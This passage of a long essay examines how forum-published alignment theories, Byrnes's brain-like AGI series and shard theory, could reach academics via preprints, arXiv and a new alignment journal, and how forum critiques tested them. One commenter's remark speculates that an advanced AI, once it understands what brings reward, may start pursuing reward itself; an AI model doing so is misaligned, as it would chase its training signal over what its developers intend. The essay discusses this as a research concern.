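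The benefit depends on who the author is and on how reliably reviewers tell good work from bad, which researchers have tested in experiments. If a professor of neuroscience posted a theory of the hypothalamus almost anywhere, colleagues would probably look at it. Byrnes, Pope and Turner had no record in neuroscience, so a journal's acceptance would have added more to their credibility than to a professor's. Manheim thought that early-career researchers also need a record that others can easily assess.

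*Communication or Credentialing*, an essay on a blog of the London School of Economics, describes the journal article as "the baseline price of admission". On this view, publication only gives authors a chance to be heard, and they must still persuade people afterwards. Byrnes would still have had to email neuroscientists, but more of them might have read on if he had linked to an article in a journal they knew.

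### What academics say about the alignment community

In December 2025 Transformer published an article by Celia Ford on the insularity of AI safety. It quotes several academics on how their colleagues see the field. Krueger told Ford that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment and the wider existential-risk community as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder also spends heavily on AI safety, so the article did not come from opponents of the field.

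Both academics were talking about a field and its community, and publishing in a journal would not have changed the field. But much of Byrnes's neuroscience makes sense without any mention of AGI, so he could have written an article about the cortex or the hypothalamus for readers who had never heard of alignment. On LessWrong, readers see the connection to alignment before they reach the neuroscience. They may also see unrelated posts, which according to Transformer include some about transhumanism and "techno-eugenics".

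Krueger had written on the forum that LessWrong endorsed arguments with crucial unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He wrote that machine-learning researchers who see this conclude that people there are at the peak of "mount stupid", where someone knows very little but feels very confident. He thought, however, that many of the arguments contained important intuitions that careful technical work could rescue.

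Krueger used "rigour" mostly to mean either formal definitions and proofs or well-conducted experiments. The main texts on the brain-based theories rely on neither, so machine-learning researchers might have found them unconvincing in any outlet. A neuroscience journal that publishes theoretical articles would have suited these texts better than the machine-learning venues Krueger recommended.

### The theory's reputation and the author's career

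A lack of journal articles can hurt an author's career without hurting the theory, or the reverse. Universities often judge researchers by prestigious publications and citation counts, as Trueblood notes, so forum posts count for little when someone applies for an academic job. Pope, who was still a doctoral student, had the most to lose if he wanted to stay in academia. Byrnes had little to lose because his funding did not depend on journal articles.

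Byrnes's funding did not improve his theory's standing among neuroscientists. If a neuroscientist ignores the theory because it is on LessWrong, Byrnes still gets paid, but he may miss a correction and never find out.

Hadfield-Menell described this second kind of harm in the Twitter argument. He said his experiences with the LessWrong community affected how much he cited the site and whether he recommended it to his students. A theory published there could lose readers because of how other people on the site had treated him.

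### Machine-learning testimony and neuroscience

Apart from Rice's logged hours, few measurements support this case. The evidence that academics distrust LessWrong consists of what a handful of them have said, and Krueger's post is one person's recollection of a few conversations. Transformer cites a Pew Research Center survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, but that survey did not measure whether scientists trust forum posts.

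Almost all the testimony also comes from people in machine learning. Krueger wrote that his point was not specific to that field, but that he knew other academic communities less well. None of these academics described a neuroscientist who had refused to read Byrnes or shard theory because of where the work appeared. The one former neuroscientist who commented on Krueger's post preferred the forums.

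Many machine-learning researchers associate LessWrong with years of arguments about AI risk, but most neuroscientists probably don't know the site. If so, the brain-based theories suffered more from obscurity than from hostility among neuroscientists, and a journal article could have reduced obscurity more easily than hostility.

Esben Kran, who came to AI safety from statistics and computational modelling, said during the Twitter argument that machine-learning venues were fairly forgiving to outsiders but that neuroscience was "absolutely horrible" in this respect. If Kran is right, Byrnes would have had a poor chance of getting into a neuroscience journal, but acceptance would have greatly increased his credibility.

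## The case for doing both

The third position is to discuss ideas on a forum while they are still changing, then put the result into a form that academics can cite. Even an author with little chance of getting into a neuroscience journal can do this. The simplest way is to upload the text as a preprint. An author can also rewrite it as a paper for arXiv, the main preprint server in machine learning, or submit it to a new journal for alignment research.

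### Posting the series as a preprint

Byrnes turned *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* into a preprint in 2025, three years after he finished the series. He hired someone to write scripts that converted the posts into a PDF, and put the 225-page result on OSF, a free server for research in any field. Readers who want to print or cite the series can now get the PDF from its forum page.

The presentation changed only slightly. The abstract follows the LessWrong introduction almost word for word, but calls the posts "chapters" and omits a remark to readers who find the whole subject "weird or stupid". A DOI, a permanent code that still leads to a document if its web address changes, is a more useful addition. Academic search engines can also list the series as a single work and attach citations to it. Both changes bring the series closer to what Chou wants from work that Astera funds.

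A preprint also gives critics a fixed text. OSF holds two versions of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, each with its own DOI, so critics can specify which one they are criticizing. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* describes the January 2026 revision of the posts, in which Byrnes added an overview that the original 2025 PDF lacks. It covers who would accept or reject his claim about learning from scratch. He expects support from computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly, and opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker.

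The preprint did not lead to any formal review of the theory. Sciety, a website that collects public reviews of preprints, lists none for either version. The comments on the posts remain on LessWrong, so a neuroscientist who reads only the PDF may see less criticism than someone who reads the posts.

Byrnes had first submitted the PDF to arXiv, but its moderators rejected it without giving a reason. He guessed that the cause was the layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mixture of subjects with little mathematics. He concluded that OSF was fine, which is true if the aim is to have something to cite. But a neuroscientist learns very little about a theory's quality from its presence on OSF.

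### Rewriting posts for arXiv

arXiv holds nearly three million manuscripts, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics. In the comments on *Publish or perish*, Krueger's 2023 post, Manheim advised alignment researchers to start by writing papers for it. He thought they would get many of the benefits of academic publication without the costs of peer review, though also less feedback. He added that an author could submit the same manuscript to a journal, read the reviewers' reports, and only then decide whether to finish the process.

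This last suggestion would have suited Byrnes, who could have heard specialists' objections to one of his claims without committing to a year of revisions. It is less fair to the reviewers, who are usually unpaid and would be reviewing a paper that its author might withdraw.

Manheim followed his own advice when he and Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, expanded one of Garrabrant's forum posts into a preprint on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Manheim estimated that the expansion took about a hundred hours, including other people's help. He reported in 2022 that the paper had received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 since, and he thought the exposure was very worthwhile. This is only one success, chosen by someone who recommends the method. The paper also sorts a known problem into categories, which makes it much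 easier to condense than a theory of the brain.

Alignment researchers disagree about whether arXiv's moderators want such work. One researcher argued in 2022 that many forum posts could easily go on arXiv, and that submitting a post that already looked like a paper might take less than an hour. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, submitted a post about how a small network learns. The moderators rejected his PDF as a blog post, then rejected a properly typeset version without explanation. This surprised other researchers, who considered the post solid machine-learning research.

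In the discussion under Krueger's post, a commenter said arXiv's moderators had made it fairly explicit that they did not want forum posts unless authors put a lot of effort into content and formatting. The researcher who had given the original advice replied that he did not know where this claim came from. Another participant called it overstated, pointing to papers clearly from the alignment community that arXiv had accepted despite unimpressive formatting. Manheim said he had worked on two successful adaptations, both substantially rewritten. He had also posted papers without a university affiliation and had no trouble, even with one he now considers poorly researched.

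These accounts are compatible. arXiv does not ban alignment research, but its moderators expect a research paper, and authors cannot always predict what the moderators will accept as one. The moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their fields and do not give feedback. Authors can appeal, but arXiv sometimes requires them to get the paper into a journal first. It also warns that a rejection will bring closer scrutiny of later submissions.

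Since then arXiv has tightened its rules:

- **Review and position papers in computer science.** In *Attention Authors* (2025), published on 31 October, arXiv announced that a journal or conference must accept these papers after peer review before authors can submit them to its computer science section. A review paper surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a view. Authors must send proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI.
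- **First-time authors.** Until January 2026, an email address from a university or similar institution was often enough. Newcomers to a section now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the field.
- **All sections.** *Policies for specific content types*, a page of arXiv's guidance, lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research among the things it typically refuses. It accepts books if they contain new results or up-to-date reviews that would interest professional researchers, but not usually textbooks.

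arXiv introduced the first rule because AI-written review papers were overwhelming its moderators. It maintains that this is not technically a new policy, but *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) treats it as one in practice. The rule does not cover arXiv's neuroscience section, which belongs to quantitative biology. However, 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes arXiv as saying that other sections may choose to do the same if they have the same problem.

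The new rule affects shard theory more than Byrnes's neuroscience. Pope and Turner's central post argues for a view about how values form and what that implies for AI, so a computer science moderator could easily class a paper version as a position paper. In 2022 they could have tried to post it straight away. Now a journal or conference would have to accept it first, so Manheim's advice to begin with a preprint would no longer work on arXiv. The rule is less of an obstacle to papers that report experiments, which shard theory researchers did later post on arXiv.

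Other servers still accept position papers. Stanford Libraries, for example, responded to the change by inviting Stanford authors to use the university's repository, which also provides a DOI. Authors who post elsewhere mainly lose arXiv's readership.

Byrnes could write an article on whether the cerebellum learns from scratch and submit it to the neuroscience section, where the computer science rule would not apply. He might need an endorsement, but he already corresponds with neuroscientists who could provide one. The complete series is harder to place because a moderator could reasonably see it as partly a textbook and partly a proposal for future research. He wrote it to bring readers with no prior knowledge to the edge of current research, and it ends with open questions and advice on entering the field.

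### A journal for alignment research

Neither kind of preprint gives the author a specialist's assessment. The founders of the Alignment Journal want to provide one for theoretical work that deserves more scrutiny than a blog post gets but doesn't suit machine-learning conferences. Their plans address several of forum authors' complaints about journals.

The journal intends to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper. One formula the founders suggested starts with $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week the reviewer finishes before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, though not at the beginning, while *Neuroscience & Biobehavioral Reviews* takes about four months.

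The same formula shows why Byrnes could not simply submit his PDF. A standard review of its 225 pages would cost $4,600, and three would cost nearly $14,000, whereas the founders think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable. They have also considered capping the number of paid pages, but a reviewer would then have to read all 225 pages and be paid for only some of them. A standard review of a 30-page paper on one of Byrnes's claims would cost $700.

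Each accepted paper will also carry a second abstract, written by a reviewer. It will summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, relate it to earlier research, and suggest who would benefit from reading it. Authors who cannot agree on the wording with the reviewer and editor may withdraw the paper. The founders tried this in 2025 for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference, where they paid reviewers $100 extra for the abstract and found very little conflict with authors. In one of these abstracts, the reviewer warned that the paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic.

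A neuroscientist deciding whether to read Byrnes would learn much more from such an abstract than from a LessWrong score or from knowing only that a journal had accepted the paper. Reviewers' names will normally be public once the journal accepts a paper, so the neuroscientist could also check whether the reviewers knew the subject.

The founders originally expected to take submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. By about September, according to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, they were starting to invite selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. ODYSSEY's experience is encouraging, but conference deadlines may have helped. Its reviewers sent their first reports promptly but replied slowly to authors after the conference.

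### Whether the journal suits a brain-based theory

The founders have said that they can review a field well only if they have a good editor for it. For neuroscience they have Andrew Saxe, one of the eight senior editors and a professor of theoretical neuroscience and machine learning at University College London. He studies the mathematics of learning in neural networks and applies it to the brain, including how knowledge of concepts develops. His work is close to the question of what a cortex that learns from scratch could learn, and he would probably know whom to ask about the hypothalamus.

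Another senior editor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, complained that he had no idea what standard a LessWrong post had to meet. The board also includes Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who publishes on the forums. Authors could therefore expect some editors who understand the purpose of the work and others who will not accept that purpose as an excuse for its weaknesses.

The journal's scope is a bigger difficulty than its staff. The editors want papers that improve the understanding of AI, and say that relevance to alignment alone is not enough. They are currently unlikely to review cognitive science or mathematical psychology. They will also reject essays that set out a research agenda or a position without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. But they accept conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", and particularly want ideas that might apply to future AI systems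 built differently from today's.

Byrnes's argument that a brain-like AGI would not develop compassion unless its reward function provided for it could meet these criteria, if he stated it precisely enough. Shard theory's account of how reward shapes what a trained system wants could also meet them. An article about whether the human cerebellum learns from scratch probably would not, because it is about the brain. But both theories depend on such claims, and neuroscientists are best placed to check them.

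Authors cannot publish the same work in two journals. If Byrnes published a paper in the Alignment Journal that combined his neuroscience with its consequences for AI, he could not also publish it in a journal neuroscientists already know. He could avoid this by writing two papers, one for each audience, but that would take more time.

A smaller obstacle is that the journal requires every submission to be available on one of five preprint servers. These include arXiv and PsyArXiv, a psychology server, but not OSF's general server. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow, which could help someone submitting a position paper in computer science.

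### The extra time

Doing both takes longer than doing either properly, since the author has to write for the forum, answer comments, and then write again for academics. Byrnes objected that conference papers take time from research, and that applies here too. Rice and Manheim's experience suggests that the second version can take several times as long as the first.

Manheim answered that authors could save much of this time by making their forum posts clear to outsiders, because clear posts take far less extra work to turn into something academics can use. This applies only partly to Byrnes, whose posts were already clear. He would mainly have needed to narrow his claims and relate them to earlier research, and he eventually did some of the latter for the forum version anyway, in his 2026 overview of supporters and opponents.

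Authors also don't have to do all the work themselves. Byrnes paid someone to convert his series, and a commenter on Krueger's post wondered whether someone could convert the best forum research as a job, since that person would soon become faster at it than each author working alone. LessWrong's developers once nearly finished a tool for exporting posts as academic-looking PDFs. But Nanda's second rejection shows that good typesetting may not be enough, and a hired editor cannot answer a neuroscientist's objections for the author.

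Posting on a forum first can also save time, because the comments help an author decide which ideas to develop. An author might publish fifteen posts, see which claims hold up in the comments, and write a paper about only one. The comments are an imperfect guide, though, since a claim may hold up on LessWrong only because nobody there knows enough to refute it.

Authors who plan to publish formally later may also wait too long. Kokotajlo wrote in the same discussion that the plan had always been to do the research first and communicate it to the world when the time was right. He thought the right moment had come because so little time was left.

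## How well the forums tested the theories

The founders of the Alignment Forum expected public comments to serve as peer review, and to be faster and more thorough than a journal's. Readers have had plenty of time to check shard theory and Byrnes's series, which have both been online since 2022. Two of the most thorough checks of shard theory were a critique by an evolutionary psychologist in 2022 and a review by a recent cognitive science graduate in 2024. Readers have commented on Byrnes's series for years, and he has revised it repeatedly.

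### Miller's critique of shard theory

Geoffrey Miller, a professor of evolutionary psychology, posted a critique of shard theory, about 6,000 words long, on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, a related site for the effective altruism movement. The critique includes a Twitter poll he ran on 17 October 2022, and Pope and Turner had replied in the comments by 25 October. It therefore appeared six to seven and a half weeks after their central shard theory post of 4 September, and they replied within eight days. At many journals, a paper submitted on 4 September would still have been awaiting its first reviewers' reports on 25 October.

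Miller had taught and published in one of the relevant fields, behaviour genetics, which studies how far genetic differences between people are associated with differences in their behaviour. He had also worked on neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. But he described himself as a newcomer to alignment, and he was not a specialist on the cortex, the subject of shard theory's first assumption.

Miller's main complaint was that Pope and Turner had revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate. He pointed out that no serious version of that idea makes the mind completely blank. Even the most radical behaviourists of the 1920s accepted a few innate rewards, so Pope and Turner could not avoid the label just by including some. Still, he liked the theory's ambition and thought a revised version might survive his objections.

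### Heritable values

Miller first objected that human values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cited a 2015 analysis that combined 2,748 papers on twins, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs, and found an average heritability of 0.49. Researchers have also found moderate heritability for political, religious and moral values, and growing up in the same family explains less of the variation than many people expect. Miller considered these findings inconsistent with shard theory, particularly with the assumption that the cortex starts out random.

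Pope was surprised that anyone read the theory as a blank slate view. He had not studied behaviour genetics much, but he guessed that genes explain about 50% of the variation in a given trait, including values. That is almost exactly the figure Miller had cited against him. Pope said the theory was mainly about how genes can influence values and did not strongly predict any particular level of heritability.

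In the discussion, Byrnes suggested how heritable values could arise in a brain that learns from scratch. People may inherit different reward functions, which affect what they learn. If one child finds company more rewarding than another does, the two will probably grow up with different values, even if neither was born with any in the cortex. Another commenter pointed out that playing basketball seems rather heritable, perhaps mostly because height is.

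Turner had given a similar answer before Miller wrote. When a reader raised heritability under an earlier shard theory post, Turner replied with the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable, though he thought it unlikely that evolution had built mathematics into the brain. He suggested that genes might instead affect how well certain regions learn.

These replies answer the objection as Miller stated it, because a theory that combines inherited rewards with learning implies that values should be heritable. They do not show which inherited differences produce which values, and the reader who had raised the point earlier still thought the theory would be incomplete until someone explained that.

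Other commenters doubted whether heritability could support Miller's conclusion at all. One quoted an example from Kaj Sotala, another forum author. Nearly everyone is born with two feet, and most people who have fewer lost one through an accident or another outside cause. Genetic differences therefore explain almost none of the variation in the number of feet people have, so its heritability is close to zero, even though genes build feet. Heritability also depends on the population. If a country starts feeding all its children well, differences in diet explain less of the variation in height, so height becomes more heritable without any change in anyone's genes.

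Miller answered that this critic misunderstood the field, and admitted that he had trouble feeling curious about misconceptions he had met so often. He did correct one claim, that heritability is an upper limit on the effect of genes, explaining that errors in measuring a trait often make heritability estimates too low. On the EA Forum he asked the critic to suggest a better measure, and the critic had none.

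Both had a point. A heritability above zero is evidence that genes make some difference to a trait, which would count against a completely blank slate. But it does not show how genes make that difference, which was the subject of Pope and Turner's theory.

A commenter called tailcalled pressed Miller more effectively, pointing out that twin studies usually compare people within one culture and so cannot measure how much the culture as a whole shapes everyone's values. Tailcalled also asked for studies that linked political, religious or moral values to genetic variants. Miller agreed that there were no very good ones yet, though he expected them soon. A good journal reviewer might well have asked for the same evidence.

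### Heritability that rises with age

Miller's second objection was that if genes set up the reward circuits before birth and experience shapes the rest, heritability should fall as people grow up. The heritability of intelligence instead rises, from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Some heritable traits, such as how people vote or bring up children, do not appear until adulthood.

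Byrnes found the rise unsurprising. He imagined a girl, Alice, whose innate reward function would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who never hears any during a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she comes across the ideas and adopts them. Her genes have not changed, but she has had time to find the ideas they dispose her to like. Byrnes added that the reward function itself changes with age, since sex drive increases at puberty. Turner also saw no reason why reward circuits should be the same in both sexes or at every age.

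Tailcalled questioned whether heritability rises with age in general, and vaguely remembered a study that found the opposite for personality. Miller's own critique cites an analysis of 24 personality studies, covering 21,057 pairs of siblings, which found that heritability decreased slightly with age.

Byrnes's explanation is plausible, but he admitted that he did not know what kind of reward function would make someone receptive to authoritarianism. He also offered it after learning what the data looked like. He could probably have explained falling heritability just as easily, for example by saying that experiences accumulate. The age pattern is therefore weak evidence for or against either theory.

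### Random wiring and heritable brain structure

Miller's third objection dealt most directly with neuroscience. Pope and Turner assume that the cortex is "basically (locally) randomly initialized", meaning that its local connections start out more or less random. Miller cited studies from the Human Connectome Project, a large effort to map the brain's connections, that found genetic influences on structure throughout the cortex. One study found that genes mattered more than shared upbringing for the connections among 39 cortical regions. Others found that genes influence the pattern of myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. Miller wrote that this directly contradicted shard theory.

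Byrnes replied that the word "locally" mattered a great deal, because his theory already allows for innate large-scale wiring. He thinks this wiring and innate differences in tissue across the cortex make each part tend to learn particular kinds of patterns, but each part still has to learn them.

Suppose genes determine that a thick bundle of fibres runs from one brain region to another. Inside the second region, each fibre might still connect to whichever cells are nearby, with connections of random strength. Identical twins would then have similar bundles but different connections between individual cells. A brain scan would show only the similarity, because each point in the image averages over many thousands of neurons.

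Byrnes made his usual comparison with an untrained neural network, this time a convolutional one, a type often used for images. Its designers decide which layers connect and make it process neighbouring pixels together, but it can't recognise anything until it is trained.

Turner likewise saw no conflict with the myelin studies. His claim was that genes don't build finished circuits for tasks like recognising a dog or deciding how boldly to flirt. Genes can affect which areas get more myelin without building such circuits.

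Miller's evidence established something that neither theory denies, and did not test the claim about fine wiring. Pope and Turner were partly to blame for the misunderstanding. They put "locally" in brackets when they stated the assumption, then left the word out of their explanation, which described most of the brain's circuits as "mostly randomly initialized". Another commenter suspected that Miller thought the limits on how many connections genes can specify were too obvious to need stating, and so assumed that Pope and Turner meant something stronger.

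### Whether genes can encode a fear of death

Miller also attacked Turner's argument that genes cannot simply attach fear to the concept of death because they cannot encode where in the brain that concept will form. Miller wrote that genes build slightly different versions of an organ and the versions that work better spread, so genes never need to locate anything in a finished organ. He thought Turner's reasoning would also rule out the evolution of the spine and the retina.

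One commenter replied that Miller had treated a claim about how brains develop as a claim about evolution. Evolution can favour people who avoid death, but Turner was asking what it changes in a growing brain to make them avoid it. Babies are born with a blink reflex, so genes can apparently build that circuit directly, but they are not born afraid of death in the abstract.

Miller said he still didn't understand Turner's argument. He thought people's failure to imagine how genes could encode a fear of death did not show that genes couldn't do it. Turner then narrowed his claim, saying that genes cannot specify a circuit that fires if and only if a person is thinking about death, but that evolution can select genes that tend to produce people who, for example, care more about their own group. Miller found this somewhat helpful, and the two turned out to agree about most of the rest.

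This was probably the most useful part of the discussion, because just a few comments turned a sweeping claim about what genes can encode into a precise one.

The discussion also exposed a weak argument for learning from scratch. One participant reasoned that the genome contains only about three billion base pairs, so most of the brain must be learned. Another objected that a short program can produce a lot of output. For example, a few lines of code can print a million digits of pi. Byrnes's argument about the cerebellum also relies partly on genome size, so he would need to answer this objection. He could reply that output from a short program must follow a pattern, and that the connections of granule cells don't seem to follow one.

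### What changed after the discussion

Pope wrote that, in hindsight, he and Turner should have been clearer about the blank slate question. But in June 2024 the later review still quoted the sentence that Miller had singled out as too bold, in which Pope and Turner deny that human values are an "incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". A new reader of the central post would not learn from it that Pope puts the genetic contribution at around half.

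Miller added links to the discussion at the top of his EA Forum post but did not change his argument. He also attributed a passage by Turner to "Quintin Trout", a mixture of Pope's name and Turner's username, TurnTrout. A reader pointed out the mistake, but it is still there. Anyone who wants to know which of Miller's objections held up has to work it out from the comments, which are much longer than the critique.

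Byrnes later wrote posts about heritability in 2023 and 2025, and his revised series refers readers to both. He also continued to argue about it in the comments on Miller's critique. When a commenter called heritability basically irrelevant to debates about nature and nurture, Byrnes listed questions that heritability studies help to answer, and the commenter agreed to weaken the claim.

### A game of telephone

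Byrnes began his reply to Miller by asking what Miller thought of the post on learning from scratch, which Byrnes believed was a major source for shard theory. If so, he wrote, there had been a "game of telephone", in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. Turner confirmed that the theory owed an enormous amount to Byrnes, including to many private conversations with him in the spring of 2022. Turner said he knew of no neuroscience on which they disagreed and that Byrnes knew much more about the subject.

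Byrnes's post has a section on how innate large-scale wiring fits with learning from scratch. Pope and Turner's post reduced most of that to one word in brackets. It linked to Byrnes's post, but readers could not tell from the link which of his qualifications still applied. Miller had criticised the assumption of learning from scratch without discussing Byrnes's post, which it came from. Nobody outside the private conversations could check what Turner had learned from them.

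The theorists also used "values" to mean different things. Byrnes said that Pope and Turner use the word where he would say "desires", such as his own liking for a brand of chocolate, a river and a neighbour. If "values" includes thousands of such likings, the claim that genes do not specify them is almost obvious, because nobody thinks that each one has its own gene. Miller was thinking of broad traits such as religious or political outlook, for which the claim is much more controversial.

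Byrnes guessed that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes or wants. On this view the circuits are simple only by comparison with what people learn, so he would not have called them "crude".

Journal articles can distort each other's claims too, and reviewers often miss it. But a reviewer who knew Byrnes's work could have asked Pope and Turner to state exactly which version of learning from scratch they were assuming. On the forum, Byrnes could correct the mistake only after a critic had written 6,000 words, partly about the wrong version.

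### The 2024 review

Lawrence Chan, a former CHAI researcher, summarized shard theory in nine theses in December 2022. The ninth was that the theory is a good model of how human values form. Chan wrote that he did not know enough neuroscience or psychology to vouch for this, and that he would like to hear from experts.

Rishika, who had just finished an undergraduate degree in cognitive science, responded 18 months later, in June 2024, by going through the theses and comparing the theory of Pope and colleagues with standard accounts of learning, attention and emotion. The review grew out of an introductory course on AI safety.

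| Chan's thesis | Rishika's assessment |
|---|---|
| 1. Agents are made of shards, which influence decisions in particular contexts | Context does influence decisions, but conscious thought and emotion also play a part |
| 2. Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, not about sensations or reward | Sometimes. A person may also reach for juice out of habit, without any concept of it |
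| 3. Reward shapes how shards bid for plans | Reward circuits and the cortex influence each other, but reward does not seem to control what people are conscious of |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to what the agent ends up pursuing | Partly. People make conscious plans, and most of the ideas behind these probably come from other people |
| 5. Shards that plan ahead will take over | Not reliably, as failed diets and addiction show |
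| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the agent's architecture | Doubtful. A dog with a human's experiences would still have different values |
| 7. Designers can reliably shape values through rewards | Parents and teachers try this, but they cannot control everything or easily predict what children will learn |
| 8. AI developers need not worry that a system will learn the wrong goal from its training | Considered together with thesis 4 |
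| 9. Shard theory is a good model of how human values form | It describes learning from reward in particular contexts, but leaves out much else |

The main criticism of shard theory was that it neglects top-down influences, in which conscious goals direct attention and behaviour. Rishika contrasted these with bottom-up attention, which reward can train. In one experiment, people searched for coloured circles and earned money for finding certain colours. Those colours later caught their attention automatically, most strongly in the people who released the most dopamine. This result fits shard theory well. But someone on a diet can notice juice and decide to drink water instead, and Rishika thought a theory of human learning had to explain this too.

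Pope and Turner have a partial answer, since a shard can favour plans and a "be healthy" shard could bid against the juice. The review is more convincing on imitation and culture, because people adopt many goals that nobody has directly rewarded them for pursuing. The dog example is weaker because dogs differ from people in their innate rewards as well as their cortex, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters. A reader, Martin, also objected to this example, and Rishika replied that it was only an illustration and that the disagreement about architecture was a matter of degree.

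The review did not examine the claim that both theories depend on most, that the cortex learns from scratch. Chan had asked for experts, but the review was a well-organised summary by someone at the start of their career, who was relieved not to have made any "egregious mistakes".

That relief followed praise from a commenter who had spent 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience, specialising in the reward system. He agreed with the review and added his own objections. He thought shard theory was right about simple reinforcement learning systems but wrong about people, who also choose explicit goals through a separate process. He also doubted that advanced systems would remain indifferent to reward itself, because once a system can predict what brings reward, it may work out what reward is and start pursuing it.

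Almost two years after shard theory became public, he mentioned in passing that he had never got around to writing a critique of it. A specialist in the theory's central subject had been available, but a full critique depended entirely on whether he found the time.

### Asking for predictions

A newcomer to LessWrong asked whether shard theory made any falsifiable predictions, perhaps about biases or moral decisions. One of its authors replied that the best way to falsify the theory was to test its assumptions. It would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning. It would also probably fail to explain most human values if the brain had evolved many specialised mental modules, as many evolutionary psychologists believe.

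He explained that experiments on the theory as a whole would be harder because a person's shards depend on everything that has rewarded that person and on what the person believed at the time. Different histories can produce very different values, so the theory rules out few values or actions. He considered this appropriate because people's values vary widely.

The answer was honest, but it gave experimenters little to test. If the theory is compatible with almost any set of values, researchers cannot test it by observing people's values unless they also know those people's history of rewards. They could test it in animals or AI systems whose rewards they control. For humans, the case for the theory rests mostly on its assumptions. Turner told Miller that if the cortex did not start out locally random, he would trust the rest of his analysis less and start looking for other ways evolution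 might have shaped values.

David Udell, who summarised the theory of Pope and colleagues in August 2022, was more critical of its record. He wrote that it failed to account for some known facts about people, and that on closer inspection these failures might well falsify it. This useful warning came from someone sympathetic to the theory, weeks before the central post appeared.

### Byrnes and Blake Richards

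Byrnes also responded publicly to individual neuroscientists. In one post he discussed the views of Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher who doubted that AI could become much better than humanity. Richards had mentioned the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible tasks.

A reader complained that people misuse this theorem, because nobody cares about most possible tasks. Byrnes defended Richards by quoting a passage in which Richards had said much the same thing. The reader agreed and admitted guessing at Richards's argument. Byrnes then turned a section he had cut from his draft into a separate explanation of the theorem. The exchange was fair to Richards, but he did not take part.

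Richards would have been a good person to ask about learning from scratch. In 2019 he and 31 co-authors published a paper on how neuroscientists could use ideas from deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Byrnes now lists it among works that discuss learning and innateness as if they applied to the whole brain in the same way. He thinks Richards and his co-authors probably never considered that the cortex and the brainstem might differ greatly in this. If Byrnes is right, Richards might have found the idea interesting or known a reason to reject it. An editor could have invited Richards to review a paper on the subject, though he could have declined.

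### Corrections to Byrnes's series

When Byrnes announced the January 2026 revision, he described 15 main changes. Four of them concern the brain:

- a better overview of who accepts and who rejects learning from scratch
- an explanation of why learning from scratch is not the same as plasticity, the brain's general capacity to change
- an easier introduction to his simplified model of how the brain makes long-term predictions
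- more arguments that desires such as friendship and justice come ultimately from the hypothalamus and brainstem

None of these corrects a fact about the brain. The other 11 are mostly about AI, including new passages on language models and on what "alignment" means. Byrnes also mentions many smaller changes and corrections, some of which may be factual.

Byrnes gives some idea of who prompted the larger changes. Readers had struggled with the simplified model. A senior funder of AI safety work had told him that desires such as wanting friendship come purely from reason. Several people had argued that researchers could make brain-like AGI safe by examining its inner workings. He does not credit a neuroscientist with any of the 15 changes.

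The clearest correction of a neuroscientific number is still the 2024 change to his estimate of how much of the brain learns from scratch. It made the claim more cautious without changing the theory. His most serious known mistake was in the draft posts on social drives, and a coworker caught it before publication.

The lack of corrections could mean that the neuroscience was mostly right from the start, or that few people able to find mistakes had looked for them. The response to the revision suggests that lack of attention is at least part of the explanation. On the EA Forum, the revision's only comment was a summary the site generated automatically.

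### Who decides whether an answer is good enough

Miller received public replies from both authors, Byrnes and many other people. Public discussion was also demanding for the authors. One of shard theory's developers later wrote that he had burned out before he could get beyond the introductory material. Some readers had told him that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had thought of the same things long ago, but he felt these readers didn't understand the ideas. Journal reviewers can be just as discouraging, but there are far fewer of them, and an editor can tell the author which comments to ignore.

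A journal editor also decides whether an author has answered an objection, while forum participants have to settle that among themselves. When a commenter raised the question of how much children learn from their culture without any reward, Byrnes found it a bit hard to engage, because he was sceptical of many claims that developmental psychologists widely accept. He may have good reasons for his scepticism, but a journal editor could have asked him to set them out in the article and sent them to a developmental psychologist to review.

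In *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, Byrnes writes that as far as he knows, nobody has yet written a careful analysis of his claims about the brain. Marblestone has called his work a "remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature" in *Asterisk*'s *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, but Byrnes wants a more demanding assessment. The first of eight research projects he lists in the post is to find out whether he is "full of crap when he talks about neuroscience". He writes that if his claims about the brain are wrong, readers should throw out the whole series. He left this in when he revised the post in January 2026, almost four years after finishing the series.

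He gives the project only three stars out of five. He takes one star off because he is already confident that he is mostly right, though he calls this confidence "utterly-unjustifiable". He takes off another because a neuroscientist who tested learning from scratch thoroughly would have to study closely how the cortex learns, and that could help people build brain-like AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

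## What academic neuroscientists made of the theories

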